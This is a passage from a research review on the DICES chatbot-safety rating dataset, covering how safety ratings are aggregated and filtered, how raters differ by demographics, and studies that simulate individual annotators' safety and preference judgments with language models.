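Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply and read the earlier turns as context. They answered each safety question with "yes", "no" or "unsure". In DICES-350, eight of the 16 questions are about harmful content, four are about unfair bias, and two are about breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. The other two are about misinformation and political controversy.

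The researchers combined a rater's 16 answers into one overall rating:

- "unsafe" if at least one answer is "yes"
- "unsure" if no answer is "yes" but at least one is "unsure"
- "safe" if every answer is "no"

After filtering, just over 60% of the overall ratings in DICES-350 are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

This rule turns small differences between raters into large ones. Suppose a rater answers "yes" by mistake to 1% of the questions, independently of one another. For a harmless reply, the chance of at least one mistaken "yes" is

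1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

A rater who makes this mistake on 2% of the questions would call 28% of harmless replies unsafe. Predicting the 16 answers separately would at least show which question a predicted "unsafe" comes from.

### The raters and the quality filter

The researchers wanted 120 American raters, 10 in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. They recruited 123 and removed 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. To judge speed, they checked how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time, which was two minutes.

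The remaining 104 raters are less evenly spread than planned. They include 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. By race, 25 are White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The counts before and after filtering show that the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men, 5 of the 62 women and none of the Latine raters. The filter changed the panel's make-up as well as its reliability. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

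The number of raters also differs between studies that use DICES. The DICES paper reports 36,400 ratings, which is 350 conversations × 104 raters. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues list 104 raters but only 36,050 labels, which is 350 × 103. Either one rater is missing or the total is a mistake. Their lists of training and test data contain 43,050 labels, or 350 × 123, so the experiments appear to have included the 19 raters whom the DICES researchers removed.

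Lo and colleagues also list 123 people in their PersEval experiments. Sorensen and colleagues' study of value profiles has 160 annotators, which matches the number in DICES-990 after filtering, so the study's results concern different raters and conversations.

Including the removed raters can make individual prediction look more useful than it is. Suppose ten of the 123 raters each gave every conversation the same label, and a text-only model matched those labels 60% of the time. A model given the raters' IDs could match all of them. This would raise overall accuracy by 10 × 40 / 123, or about 3 percentage points, but the gain would have nothing to do with what people consider unsafe. Hurried raters who answered at random would instead lower every model's score.

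### What dense ratings make possible

Every DICES-350 rater judged every conversation, so differences in how strict they seem can't come from rating different conversations. With 350 ratings each, the standard error of a rater's rate of "unsafe" answers is only about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can also repeatedly draw five raters at random to see how much the majority label of an ordinary small panel would vary.

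The dataset samples conversations much less thoroughly than raters. For example, about 7% of the conversations are about medical topics, so a model has only around 25 from which to learn how a rater reacts to medical advice. Each rater rated each conversation only once, so the raters' consistency can't be measured and the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

### Who disagrees

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together. In one conversation they use as an example, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

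To see whether such differences hold across conversations, the researchers fitted multilevel models, which have a baseline for every rater and every conversation. In simplified form,

rating_ij = μ + β·x_j + a_i + u_j + e_ij

This model is Hu and Collier's regression with an added term, u_j, for rater j's strictness. The profile x_j covers race, gender, age and education. The published models use an ordered scale, from "safe" through "unsure" to "unsafe".

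| Model | Variance explained by the listed characteristics | Variance explained in total |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation baselines only | 0% | 58.8% |
| With demographics and collection phase | 28.1% | 60.4% |
| With combinations of race and the other characteristics | 29.7% | 60.4% |

Demographics barely increase the total, because each rater's baseline already includes any constant effect of age or race. They therefore add little for a rater whose labels the model has seen. They could matter more for a new rater, but the 28.1% overstates their contribution because it also includes the collection phase. The data came from three phases of rating, which differed in their raters, countries and conversations, and the largest differences in the analysis were between phases.

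Homan and colleagues also report how well each model predicts ratings it was not fitted to. The total score improves by 16% when demographics and phase are added to the model, but this is probably an artefact. Of the 252 raters, 44 did not report their race, and statistical software normally drops such people from any model that includes race. A model fitted to fewer ratings automatically gets a better total.

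The comparison is cleaner for the conversations where experts rated the level of harm. Letting the model vary the effect of harm level by rater improved the score by 39 points, while adding combinations of race with other characteristics improved it by only 6. Both improvements are small for tens of thousands of ratings, but they suggest that raters differ in their sensitivity to harm in ways their demographics don't capture.

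Race alone had no clear effect for the main groups, and the effect of gender was uncertain, but the combination of the two mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older groups gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the main text, but a figure caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age. Some groups were very small, such as the Indigenous group, which had 10 raters.

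How much the raters in a group agree depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters had the highest agreement after correction for chance, while White raters had the highest by a simpler measure, the share who chose their group's most popular answer. The measures can differ because raters in a group that usually answers "safe" will often agree by chance alone.

### Why individual raters diverge

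Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover the rules that individual DICES raters follow. They had a language model mark which concepts appear in each conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject or asking a follow-up question. For each of the 123 raters, a learning program then searched for combinations of concepts that predict "unsafe". Each rater's model predicts "unsafe" if a conversation contains any of these combinations, and "safe" otherwise. This suits DICES, where a single "yes" is enough to make a conversation unsafe.

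The researchers compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels, and found three patterns among raters who were stricter than the experts:

- Some called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot answered safely. They had misunderstood which part to judge.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
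- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited more talk about a harmful topic.

A model could learn to predict all three habits, but a dataset builder should handle them differently. The builder should correct the misunderstanding with clearer instructions and set a policy on whether changing the subject is good enough.

This analysis captures only part of the disagreement with experts, because the rules can only make a prediction more unsafe. In DICES-350, the expert label differs from the raters' majority label for 34% of conversations. The expert label is "unsafe" and the majority label "safe" for 30% of conversations, and the reverse is true for 4%.

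It also isn't clear how well the rules predict a rater's labels for new conversations. The accuracy tests used other safety datasets, with five language models as the annotators. The rules matched the models' labels 71% to 83% of the time, but people may be less consistent than these models.

Oesterling and colleagues also learned rules from the majority labels of demographic groups. One rule, found for millennials but not for older raters, covers a kind, encouraging chatbot that changes the subject after a false claim. It applies to a conversation where the user insists the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asks about Mount Everest. The researchers warn against using such group rules to predict individual raters' judgments.

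### Testing predictions for one rater

The complete matrix of ratings makes it easy to test predictions for a single rater fairly:

1. Set aside 70 of the 350 conversations and hide everybody's ratings of them.
2. Find the rater's most common answer on the other 280, for the own-majority baseline.
3. Train a model on the 280 conversations with rater IDs, or put some of the rater's past ratings in a prompt.
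4. Predict the rater's answers for the 70 hidden conversations.
5. Compare the score with those of the own-majority baseline, a text-only model and a model that receives another rater's past ratings.
6. Repeat with a different 70 until every conversation has been in the test set once.

The last step matters because a score based on 70 ratings is imprecise. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for all 350 ratings. To test predictions for a new rater, researchers should also exclude all of that rater's ratings from training and supply only a few, perhaps 20, at prediction time.

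Accuracy alone may not show whether a model has learned more than a rater's most common answer. Suppose a rater calls 70 of 100 test conversations safe and 30 unsafe. Always predicting "safe" gives an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only (0.82 + 0) / 2 = 0.41. A model that correctly identifies 50 of the 70 safe conversations and 20 of the 30 unsafe ones also has an accuracy of 70%, but its macro-F1 is (0.77 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.67.

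| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 for "safe" | F1 for "unsafe" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Model | 70% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The accuracies are equal, but only the model identifies any of the conversations the rater objects to. A safety team would probably prefer the model, even though it wrongly flags 20 safe conversations.

DICES has a third answer, "unsure". If a rater never uses it but the scoring program still counts it as a label with an F1 of zero, the constant guess scores 0.27 instead of 0.41. Studies should therefore state whether they count labels that a rater never uses.

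### Results for individual raters

Only some of the research on DICES predicts what a particular person would answer.

| Study | What it predicts or describes |
|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Individual raters' labels |
| Lo and colleagues (PersEval) | Individual raters' labels |
| Sorensen and colleagues (value profiles) | Individual raters' labels |
| Xu and colleagues (DEM-MoE) | Individual raters' labels |
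| Oesterling and colleagues | Rules behind individual raters' labels and groups' majority labels |
| Homan and colleagues | Differences between demographic groups |

Orlikowski and colleagues plot their macro-F1 scores for safety but don't print the values. As on their other four tasks, IDs helped much more than demographic attributes for known raters, and neither made much difference for new raters.

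| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations | 244 conversations, 123 raters | 70 conversations, the same 123 raters |
| New raters | 350 conversations, 86 raters | The same 350 conversations, 25 raters |

In the test on new raters, the text-only model had trained on 86 people's ratings of every test conversation, so demographics could add less. There was also little data on each group, since even the most common combinations of age, gender, race and education had only six raters each. Demographics didn't help in these conditions, but a dataset with thousands of raters would be a stronger test.

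Fine-tuning on the text alone also did better than prompting, although the prompt put the model at a disadvantage. The prompt had the model judge the safety of the whole conversation, whereas the raters judged only the last reply. It also mentioned harmful content, bias and policy violations but left out misinformation and political controversy, either of which was enough to make a rating "unsafe". A fairer prompt would include the questions the raters answered and the rule for combining them. With the larger Llama 3 70B, adding attributes to the prompt lowered the safety score.

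Xu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on DICES, with an average error of 0.49 for their prompted model and about 0.63 for their fine-tuned one. Both did better than always predicting the average rating, but a better constant guess is available. If "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" count as 0, 1 and 2, always predicting "safe" with the label shares of DICES-350 gives an error of

0.06 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 = 0.72

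By this standard, the fine-tuned model learned rather little, while the prompted model still did clearly better than a constant guess. Xu and colleagues' prompted model was also much larger than their fine-tuned one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

In PersEval, the best macro-F1 on new conversations was 0.434, while always predicting "safe" would score about 0.25 if the label shares were the same. Part of the improvement over using text alone may come from the raters whom the DICES researchers removed. Repeating the test on the 104 remaining raters, with a baseline that always predicts each rater's most common label, would help show how much.

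Sorensen and colleagues' study of value profiles is still the best evidence that past ratings help predict an unfamiliar rater's judgments. On DICES, just two shared profiles captured more than half of the benefit, perhaps mainly by separating strict raters from lenient ones. This fits the multilevel analysis, in which baseline differences between raters and between conversations accounted for much of the variation.

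### Predicting an average or a group

The earlier *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with the average human rating, which is easier to predict than individual ratings. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use averages in this way. Alipour and colleagues cite the 2024 study for its warning that a model's ratings can correlate significantly with those of every demographic group without matching any one group reliably better than another.

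A model can match the average well and individuals badly, because averaging over many raters removes most of their noise and personal views. If all raters' labels have the same spread, then

average correlation between model and rater = (correlation between model and panel average) × (average correlation between rater and panel average)

This follows because the model's covariance with the panel average is the mean of its covariances with the individual raters. Suppose a model's correlation with the average is 0.6 and the raters' mean correlation with the average is 0.5. The model's mean correlation with individual raters is then only 0.3. The model could be a useful substitute for the average but a poor predictor of any one rater's judgments.

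In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 7B, GPT-4o and Llama 2 7B a user's prompt with a demographic description and asked for a risk score from 0 to 1. The prompts came from DICES, with some additions by a language model. The models scored the prompts rather than the chatbot replies that DICES raters judged. The researchers didn't predict the judgments of individuals or real groups, and they didn't compare the scores with human ratings.

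The descriptions changed the scores somewhat. GPT-4o's average score was 0.46 for people aged 40 or over, 0.36 for those aged 18 to 25, 0.43 for White people and 0.38 for Asian people. The researchers summarise such differences as demographic sensitivity, the average squared distance between each group's mean score and the overall mean. They report 0.119 for GPT-4o in a table and 0.092 in the text, but neither value is consistent with these averages. If the overall mean is 0.41, the two age groups are each 0.05 away from it, which gives a sensitivity of 0.0025.

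Naseem and colleagues treat low sensitivity as desirable. That makes sense if a model should apply one safety standard to everyone, but not if it should represent a varied panel. A model that ignored the descriptions would get a perfect score of zero, but it would fail to reproduce the gap of 34 percentage points between Black and White raters on the lynching conversation.

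## Simulating individual evaluators of preference data

Annotators of preference data, whom many studies call evaluators, compare two chatbot replies, whereas DICES raters judge whether a single reply is safe. The model is given a conversation and two candidate responses, r_A and r_B, and predicts whether annotator j prefers A, prefers B or is neutral.

Strictness matters less in comparisons than in ratings. Suppose annotator j privately gives a response r the value u_j(r). In a simple model, the annotator

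- prefers A if u_j(r_A) − u_j(r_B) > t_j
- prefers B if u_j(r_B) − u_j(r_A) > t_j
- is neutral otherwise.

A strict annotator gives both responses lower values, so strictness cancels out in the comparison, but the threshold t_j does not. Annotators with a high threshold often answer "neutral", so a model can predict many of their labels without knowing which responses they like.

Individual preferences seem to differ a lot from the average. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 with one method of turning votes into ranks and 0.43 with another. The large gap between these figures suggests that much of the difference between individual and overall rankings is noise, probably because each user voted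 on few pairs of models.

### Judging from a profile

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave four language models a description of a person and asked which of two responses that person would choose, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4, now several generations old, did best. It was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, the only one of their four datasets with people's choices between chatbot responses, and 63.5% of the time on OpinionQA's survey questions.

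The profiles probably contribute little to GPT-4's score on PRISM. When Dong and colleagues removed everything except the person's religion, GPT-4 correctly predicted 723 of 995 choices, compared with 720 of 991 with the full profile, or 72.7% in both cases. They note that one response in a PRISM pair is often so much better that the choice is obvious no matter who is choosing.

A judge that rewards general quality can therefore appear to predict individual preferences. *APM* (2026) tested this with a newer judge, gpt-oss-120b, which scored how well responses suited a particular user. The judge scored a large model's responses 16% to 30% higher than a small model's, although neither model had any information about the user. Giving the judge a profile of the user reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

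### Letting the judge abstain

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to state their certainty from 1 to 100, so that a dataset builder could discard predictions below a chosen threshold. This involves a trade-off between two quantities:

coverage = (number of predictions kept) / (number of items)

accuracy when kept = (number of kept predictions that are right) / (number kept)

They set the threshold at 80. The table shows GPT-4's results.

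| Dataset and profile | Predictions kept | Accuracy when kept | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full profile | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% |
| PRISM, religion only | 92 of 995 | 88% | 71% |
| OpinionQA, full profile | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| OpinionQA, religion only | 10 of 3,015 | 40% | 59% |

On OpinionQA, GPT-4 became much less confident when given less information about the person, as it should. On PRISM, its confidence and accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the predictions it kept were probably easy choices for anyone. Keeping only these predictions would discard 88% of the items, including most of those on which people disagree.

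The researchers also tried a "tie" option, but the models rarely used it. A tie means something different from low certainty, because an annotator who answers "neutral" has made a judgment, whereas a model that abstains leaves the label missing.

People given only the profile did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 OpinionQA items, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. This similarity suggests that the profiles lacked the necessary information. Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 outperformed people on high-certainty items, 79.2% to 71.4%, but these figures cover only 48 and 42 items respectively, too few to establish a difference.

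Stated certainty was less useful in a test of GPT-5.2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the model saw a user's query, stored memories about the user and two responses. Its stated confidence averaged 76.6 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong, so no threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones well. The researchers also kept only the pairs on which GPT-5.2 gave the same answer after they swapped the order of the responses. On the 80 pairs kept from one group of 110, it was right 57.5% of the time, the same score as always giving the more common answer.

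### Film characters as stand-ins

Javadi, Abedin and Flek (2025), in *CINEMETRIC*, describe each annotator to the model through film characters. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the annotator's demographics and five of their labels, then names five film characters who resemble them and explains each choice.
2. The model checks that each character exists, and the system keeps the first three that pass.
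3. The model plays each character in turn and predicts a label for the new item.
4. The majority of the three answers becomes the prediction. If all three differ, the system uses the first character's answer.

For one Asian mother aged 55 to 64, the model chose Mulan, Helen Parr from *The Incredibles* and Evelyn Wang from *Everything Everywhere All At Once*. Their toxicity ratings for "Denying genocide is a crime!" were 2, 0 and 0, so the prediction was 0. Mulan and Evelyn Wang are also Asian women, which shows how easily such matching can turn into stereotyping.

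Javadi and colleagues tested the method on OpinionQA and on the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used, with 100 annotators and ten test items each. The table shows accuracy on the toxicity ratings, which have five possible values.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Medium 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 37.2% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 27.3% |
| Demographics and past labels, without playing characters | 43.3% | 47.5% | 52.8% | 35.5% |
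| Film characters | 46.9% | 49.6% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the annotator's past labels. Playing the characters added only 2 to 4 points, and some of that may have come from voting over three answers. On OpinionQA, the characters raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points for three of the models and lowered Mistral's by 4. Neither dataset contains choices between chatbot responses, so it isn't clear whether the method would work for preference data.

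### How PersonaJudge works

He and colleagues tested individual prediction directly on preference data. They took 700 conversations about helpfulness and 700 about harmlessness from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Their 32 annotators were trained professionals. Each set had 21 annotators, and ten people worked on both. Three people judged each conversation, and each annotator judged 100 conversations per set, for a total of 2,100 judgments per set and 4,200 overall.

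The annotators first chose A, B or neutral while the interface logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. The first stage took just under a minute per item on average, and the second took about five minutes.

The researchers put 40 of each annotator's items in a pool of possible examples and used the other 60 for testing. PersonaJudge, their method, splits each prediction into two steps:

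1. The prompt contains examples of the annotator's judgments, marked "preference" or "no preference". The model decides whether the annotator would have a preference about the new pair. If not, the prediction is "neutral".
2. If the model predicts a preference, a second prompt shows only examples in which the annotator preferred A or B. The model then chooses between them.

As far as possible, half the examples in the first prompt are neutral, and half of those in the second favour A. The model therefore has to infer from the content of the examples when an annotator finds two responses equally good, because the share of neutral examples doesn't show how often that annotator is neutral. The researchers skipped the first prompt for two helpfulness annotators who were hardly ever neutral.

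He and colleagues varied three factors, with four options each:

- **Content of the examples:** labels alone, labels with interface logs, labels with spoken reasoning, or all three
- **Number of examples:** one, two, four or eight
- **Model:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier

These make 64 settings. With 21 annotators and 60 test items each, the experiment produced 80,640 predictions for each set of conversations.

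### Which examples helped

The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and, where there are examples, over the number of examples. The base judge uses the same two steps but has no information about the annotator. A random guess among the three labels would have an accuracy of 0.333.

| Content of the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (base judge) | 0.452 | 0.496 |
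| Labels | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Labels and interface logs | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Labels and spoken reasoning | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| All three | 0.469 | 0.510 |

Spoken reasoning helped on both tasks, while interface logs lowered accuracy whether or not the prompt also contained reasoning. A long list of clicks and pauses contains little information about why someone chose a response. Simpler summaries, such as how long a person spent on each response, might work better, but the researchers didn't test them.

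More examples helped up to a point. On harmlessness, accuracy rose from 0.444 with one example to 0.500 with four, then only to 0.503 with eight.

The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that include spoken reasoning. This setting raised accuracy from 0.482 to 0.581 on harmlessness and from 0.500 to 0.558 on helpfulness. They chose it after comparing all 64 settings on the same test items, so these improvements are probably somewhat overestimated. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three settings significantly outperformed the base judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

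Providing reasoning also takes an annotator much longer, about 49 minutes for eight harmlessness examples compared with about seven and a half minutes for eight labels alone. On average, the reasoning added 1.6 points of accuracy on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness.

### Who benefited

Much of the improvement on harmlessness seems to come from predicting "neutral" more often. Annotators chose "neutral" 43.9% of the time, but the base judges predicted it for only 1% to 2% of items. With examples, the judges predicted it for 10% to 20%, depending on the model.

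The results for individual annotators support this explanation. Averaged over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16 settings on harmlessness, examples improved accuracy for nine annotators and reduced it for twelve. The base judge had been right less than half the time for each of the nine. The largest gain, from 0.183 to 0.631, was for someone who must have chosen neutral very often, since the base judge nearly always chose A or B. Without this person, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average gain across these settings would have been about zero.

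A base judge that predicted "neutral" at a realistic rate would therefore have been a harder baseline to beat. Builders who use balanced examples could also add the missing information about frequency. If the model gives "neutral" a probability q and the annotator is neutral at a rate r, one correction is

corrected odds of neutral = q / (1 − q) × r / (1 − r)

For example, if q is 0.4 and the annotator is neutral 70% of the time, the corrected probability is 61%, so the prediction changes to "neutral". This formula assumes that the balanced examples gave the model a 50% base rate for neutral answers. The models predicted "neutral" much less often than half the time, so a builder would need to adjust the correction using real labels.

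### Testing whether the predictions are personal

He and colleagues did not need new predictions for their control with another person's examples. Several people had judged most conversations, so the researchers could compare the prediction made for one annotator with another annotator's label for the same item.

| Examples from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator being predicted | 0.477 | 0.515 |
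| Other annotators | 0.450 | 0.471 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and annotators' own examples gave better results for 15 of the 21 on harmlessness and 20 of the 21 on helpfulness. This is good evidence that the examples contain some personal information. The advantage grows with the number of examples only on harmlessness, although the researchers don't make this distinction. On helpfulness, it was already 0.040 with one example and 0.042 with eight.

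The results are much weaker on deviation items, where the annotator departs from the majority label. These make up 20.2% of the harmlessness labels and 23.3% of the helpfulness labels. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of them correctly, only slightly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing uniformly among three labels.

The method does better than random guessing at identifying when someone will dissent, but it also predicts a great deal of dissent that doesn't happen. The published scores imply the following for every 1,000 harmlessness labels:

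- The annotator departs from the majority on 202. PersonaJudge also departs on about 120 of these, and gives the correct label for 74.
- The annotator agrees with the majority on the other 798. PersonaJudge departs from it on about 381 of these.

PersonaJudge therefore predicts about 501 departures, of which only 74, or 15%, match the annotator's label. On helpfulness, the share is about 18%. Someone who used these predictions to find minority opinions would be wrong most of the time. These figures are averages over all 64 settings, so the recommended setting may do better.

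PersonaJudge also didn't significantly beat the own-majority baseline, which always predicts the annotator's most frequent label. Averaged over settings, it was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. The recommended setting scored 8 to 9 points above this baseline on each task, but it was chosen from 64 candidates, so it still needs to be tested on new annotators.

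### Who is hardest to simulate

Average accuracy ranged from 0.375 to 0.565 across annotators on harmlessness and from 0.386 to 0.655 on helpfulness. Annotators who disagreed more often with the others were harder to predict. The correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the method's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Lowmanstone and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models.

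People who often chose "neutral" were also harder to predict, especially on helpfulness. The correlation was −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness. The method correctly predicted only 24% of neutral helpfulness judgments, compared with 58% of preferences for A and 68% for B.

Among the ten annotators who worked on both tasks, those who were often neutral on one tended to be neutral on the other (a correlation of 0.73). But how well the method predicted an annotator's labels on one task was only weakly correlated with how well it did on the other (0.18). It is therefore safer to check the predictions for each annotator separately on every task, although ten people are too few to be sure.

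Some of the people who seemed hard to simulate may just have been inconsistent, but nobody judged the same pair twice, so He and colleagues couldn't check this.

### Tests since PersonaJudge's models

PersonaJudge appeared in July 2026, but its four models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Models from late 2026 are much more capable and might make better use of the same examples. Newer studies offer only indirect evidence on whether they do.

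In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best estimate of human consistency, although their simulator, GPT-4o, is also old. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots at once and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o the same conversations, along with each person's demographics and their own account of their values and how AI should behave, and had it rank the chatbots on that person's behalf.

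GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, where chance would be 25%. The favourite in each person's ranking matched the ratings they gave in the same session 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o's accuracy was about a third of the way from chance to people's own consistency. However, it reproduced the chatbots' overall strengths almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99.

The order of the conversations caused part of the problem. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%, whereas people chose them 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, which stops this bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but the bias still makes individual predictions less accurate.

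Simulated survey answers come closer to people's own consistency than simulated preferences between chatbot answers do. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites two survey projects that reached about 85% and 88% of that consistency, while GPT-4o's score of 40.1% on preference data is 58% of the evaluators' own 68.8%. The comparison is rough because the scores have different chance levels, but people may also hold steadier opinions on survey questions than on which of two similar chatbot answers is better.

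The more recent GPT-5.2 also had difficulty with such choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it predicted users' preferences correctly for 58.1% of 291 pairs, compared with 55.0% for always giving the more common answer. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The users had expressed clear preferences in all of these pairs, so neutral answers can't explain the low score.

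GPT-6 Luna did better in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), but on an easier task. Two researchers judged which answer would suit a particular student and agreed with each other on 142 of 204 comparisons, or 70%. GPT-6 Luna agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did about as well. The models were therefore as good as a human observer at guessing someone else's preference, though the test didn't include the students' own choices.

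Training on human choices may help more than using a newer model. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict human preferences between two chatbot answers that contain advertising. The best models without extra training, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly predicted the human preference (first answer, second answer or tie) about half the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did better after training on human preferences.

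Training a model on human ratings doesn't always make it good at predicting them. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that people considered personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely preferred the personalised ones. The researchers then trained reward models on human ratings to score responses as people would, but the models' scores correlated only modestly with people's ratings.

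Many other tests of personalised reward models don't use real people's choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates users whose preferences follow predefined aspects of quality or combinations of existing reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) constructs each pair so that one response follows a user's written criteria and the other violates them. Such tests show whether a model can apply a consistent standard, but real annotators waver and are often neutral.

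PersonaJudge's main test uses a real person's earlier choices to predict their later ones, with another person's examples as a control. None of these newer studies repeats that test with a model from late 2026. A study that does should also have annotators judge some pairs twice, to show how much of any remaining error is noise.

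## Whether a simulated panel disagrees as people do

A dataset builder can combine the labels predicted for each annotator into a simulated panel, but the panel can hide disagreement if it uses only each annotator's most likely label. If each of 100 annotators has a 30% chance of calling a conversation "unsafe", the most likely label for each is "safe", and the panel is unanimous.

Somewhat better information about the annotators may not help. Suppose the model can distinguish 40 strict annotators, each with a 45% chance of answering "unsafe", from 60 lenient ones, each with a 20% chance. The average is still 30%, and every probability is below one half, so the panel stays unanimous.

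The builder could instead draw each label at random, using the predicted probability. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators would always answer "unsafe" and the other 70 "safe", but the model can't tell them apart and gives each a 30% probability of answering "unsafe". Random draws would restore a split of about 70 to 30, but they wouldn't identify the dissenters.

| Method | Share predicted "unsafe" | Labels right | Real dissenters found |
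|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label for each annotator | 0% | 70 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Random draw for each annotator | about 30% | about 58 of 100 | about 9 of 30 |
| A model that can tell the annotators apart | 30% | 100 of 100 | 30 of 30 |

Random draws make the panel look more realistic but get fewer individual labels right. They also lose patterns across conversations, such as some annotators being consistently stricter than others. If the same 30 of 100 people object to all of ten similar conversations, random draws make every simulated annotator object to about three of the ten.

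Someone building a simulated panel may want it to reproduce the real group's average label, show the same spread of labels, or identify which annotators dissent. The average is the easiest to reproduce and doesn't require a panel, because a model can estimate it directly.

### Estimating a group's average

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the percentage of real annotators in each group who found it toxic. The test used 120 online comments, each rated on average by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. The models were given none of these ratings.

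The researchers split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, or how far the estimates are from the truth on average. V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Collecting more estimates reduces only the last part of the formula.

For the real labels of randomly chosen group members, μ and γ are zero. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, V is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the average of five women's labels has an expected squared error of 0.21 / 5 = 0.042. A language model's estimates have a small variance but are biased. A single estimate can therefore be more accurate than a few real labels, but any number of estimates from the same model will be less accurate than many real labels.

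Amin and colleagues found that, for women's ratings, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Single model estimates of a group's average also had lower errors than single human guesses, even when the person guessing belonged to the group.

Matching three to five labels is a modest achievement. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, an estimate of that share is typically off by 26 percentage points with three women's labels, 20 points with five, and about 6 points with 50. A model estimate could reasonably replace the very small panels that many datasets use, but not a dense set of ratings like those in DICES.

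Asking the same model again adds little, because its answers barely change. Amin and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For Gemma 3 12B, post-training cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 and raised the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, made little difference to the error.

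Low error for each group doesn't show that a model can predict how the groups differ, since predicting what people in general find toxic may be enough to achieve it. The researchers therefore tested whether estimates could predict which comments one group found more toxic than another did. For differences between men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 for guesses by group members, but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. For differences between women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people, and this gap was not significant.

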